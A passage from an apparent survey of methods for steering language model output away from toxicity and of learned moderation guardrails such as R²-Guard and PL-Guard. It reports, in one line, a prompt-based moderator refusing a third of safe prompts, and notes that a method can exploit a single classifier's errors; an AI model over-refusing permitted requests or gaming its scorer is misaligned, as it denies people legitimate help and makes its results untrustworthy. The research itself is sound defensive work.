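Here x_t is the next token, x_{<t} is the text so far, and s means that the finished text is non-toxic. The symbol ∝ means that a final step rescales the products to add up to one. The formula is the same as the probabilistic shield's, with tokens in place of actions. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.4, and the finished text has a 0.1 chance of being non-toxic after "idiot" and a 0.9 chance after "person", the new probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86 respectively.

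The last factor is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible continuation. For this calculation, TRACE replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model, which is simple enough to make the sum manageable. It also restricts the toxicity classifier to assigning each token a number between 0 and 1 and multiplying those numbers together over the text. TRACE adds about 10% to the time per token, and Weng and colleagues report that it produced less toxic text on GPT-2 and Gemma 2B than methods that need more computation. But the classifier ignores word order, and adding a word can never lower a text's toxicity score, so it can't recognize when a sentence quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

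*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) keeps a full neural classifier and approximates the sum instead. For each likely next token, the method drafts a continuation and estimates the average classifier score of similar sentences. It makes this estimate using the classifier's gradient, which shows how small changes in the text affect the score. The finished texts satisfy the constraint with a probability above 95%. However, the calculation is exact only for the simplified set of sentences near the draft, so it provides no guarantee about what the real model might write.

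Later in 2025, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* improved the look-ahead by giving a hidden Markov model access to the language model's internal state, with a nearly constant delay per token. The system can also enforce hard rules about keywords. A hard rule can reliably exclude an exact phrase but misses paraphrases of the same insult, which a toxicity score covers without guaranteeing their exclusion. In the paper's results, some competing methods produce fluent text with little variety, which suggests that they avoid toxicity by repeating bland continuations.

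Tests of these methods often use short texts. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports less toxic text than competing methods on 1,000 prompts, but each continuation is only 20 tokens long. It scores the results with Perspective as well as with the classifier that steered the text, which is important because a method can learn to exploit the errors of a single classifier.

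More recent work intervenes inside the model. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads, small components that move information between words, that cause toxic output. It then adjusts those heads or uses them to retrain the model, reducing toxicity by up to 5.34% more than other methods. The method uses probabilities to help choose the heads, not to constrain individual replies.

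All of this work controls simple attributes such as toxicity, and none of it applies a written policy with conditions and exceptions. TRACE can multiply the probabilities of two attributes, for example to produce text that is both political and non-toxic. But its word-by-word classifier couldn't represent a rule like PL-Guard's, which depends on how an answer relates to a request.

### Learned guardrails and use on live platforms

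*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) divides widely used learned guardrails into three types. Commercial services such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are efficient but opaque, and they handle context poorly. Small classifiers based on the language model BERT are fast but poor at complex or disguised text. General language models can follow a moderation prompt, though their accuracy and speed depend on how the prompt is written.

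In Kang and Li's tests, R²-Guard scored 0.882, compared with 0.733 for OpenAI's service, 0.745 for GPT-4o with worked examples, 0.772 for LlamaGuard and 0.831 for Aegis, the best single guardrail. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier. PL-Guard appeared in 2026, but its judge, Phi-3, also dates from 2024. Neither experiment shows whether rules would improve a current language model that reads the policy and the message together. R²-Guard can use better classifiers as they become available, but a more accurate and consistent classifier leaves fewer contradictions for the indirect rules to catch.

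Weighted rules make updates easier. When Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, R²-Guard handled each new category without retraining its reasoning component. Each category still needed its own classifier, which is usually the part that takes the most resources. A language model that takes its policy from the prompt needs neither retraining nor a new classifier, but in PL-Guard's test that approach refused a third of the safe prompts.

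Real policies are also more complicated than R²-Guard's list, in which no rule has an exception. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), which uses logic without weights, includes a benchmark of five moderation policies on drugs, politics, religion, bullying and fraud. Each policy is two to five pages long, and together they contain 69 clauses. Applying weighted rules to these policies would better test whether such rules can express what a platform forbids.

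Among these systems, the PSL model for Tagged came closest to use on a live platform. Fakhraei and colleagues had the company's data and help from its staff, and they wrote that the model could run independently to improve the signal from abuse reports. But they describe a prototype tested on past data and report no deployment. They left its predictions out of their main spam detector because too few users had been involved in enough reports for the rules to be informative about them.
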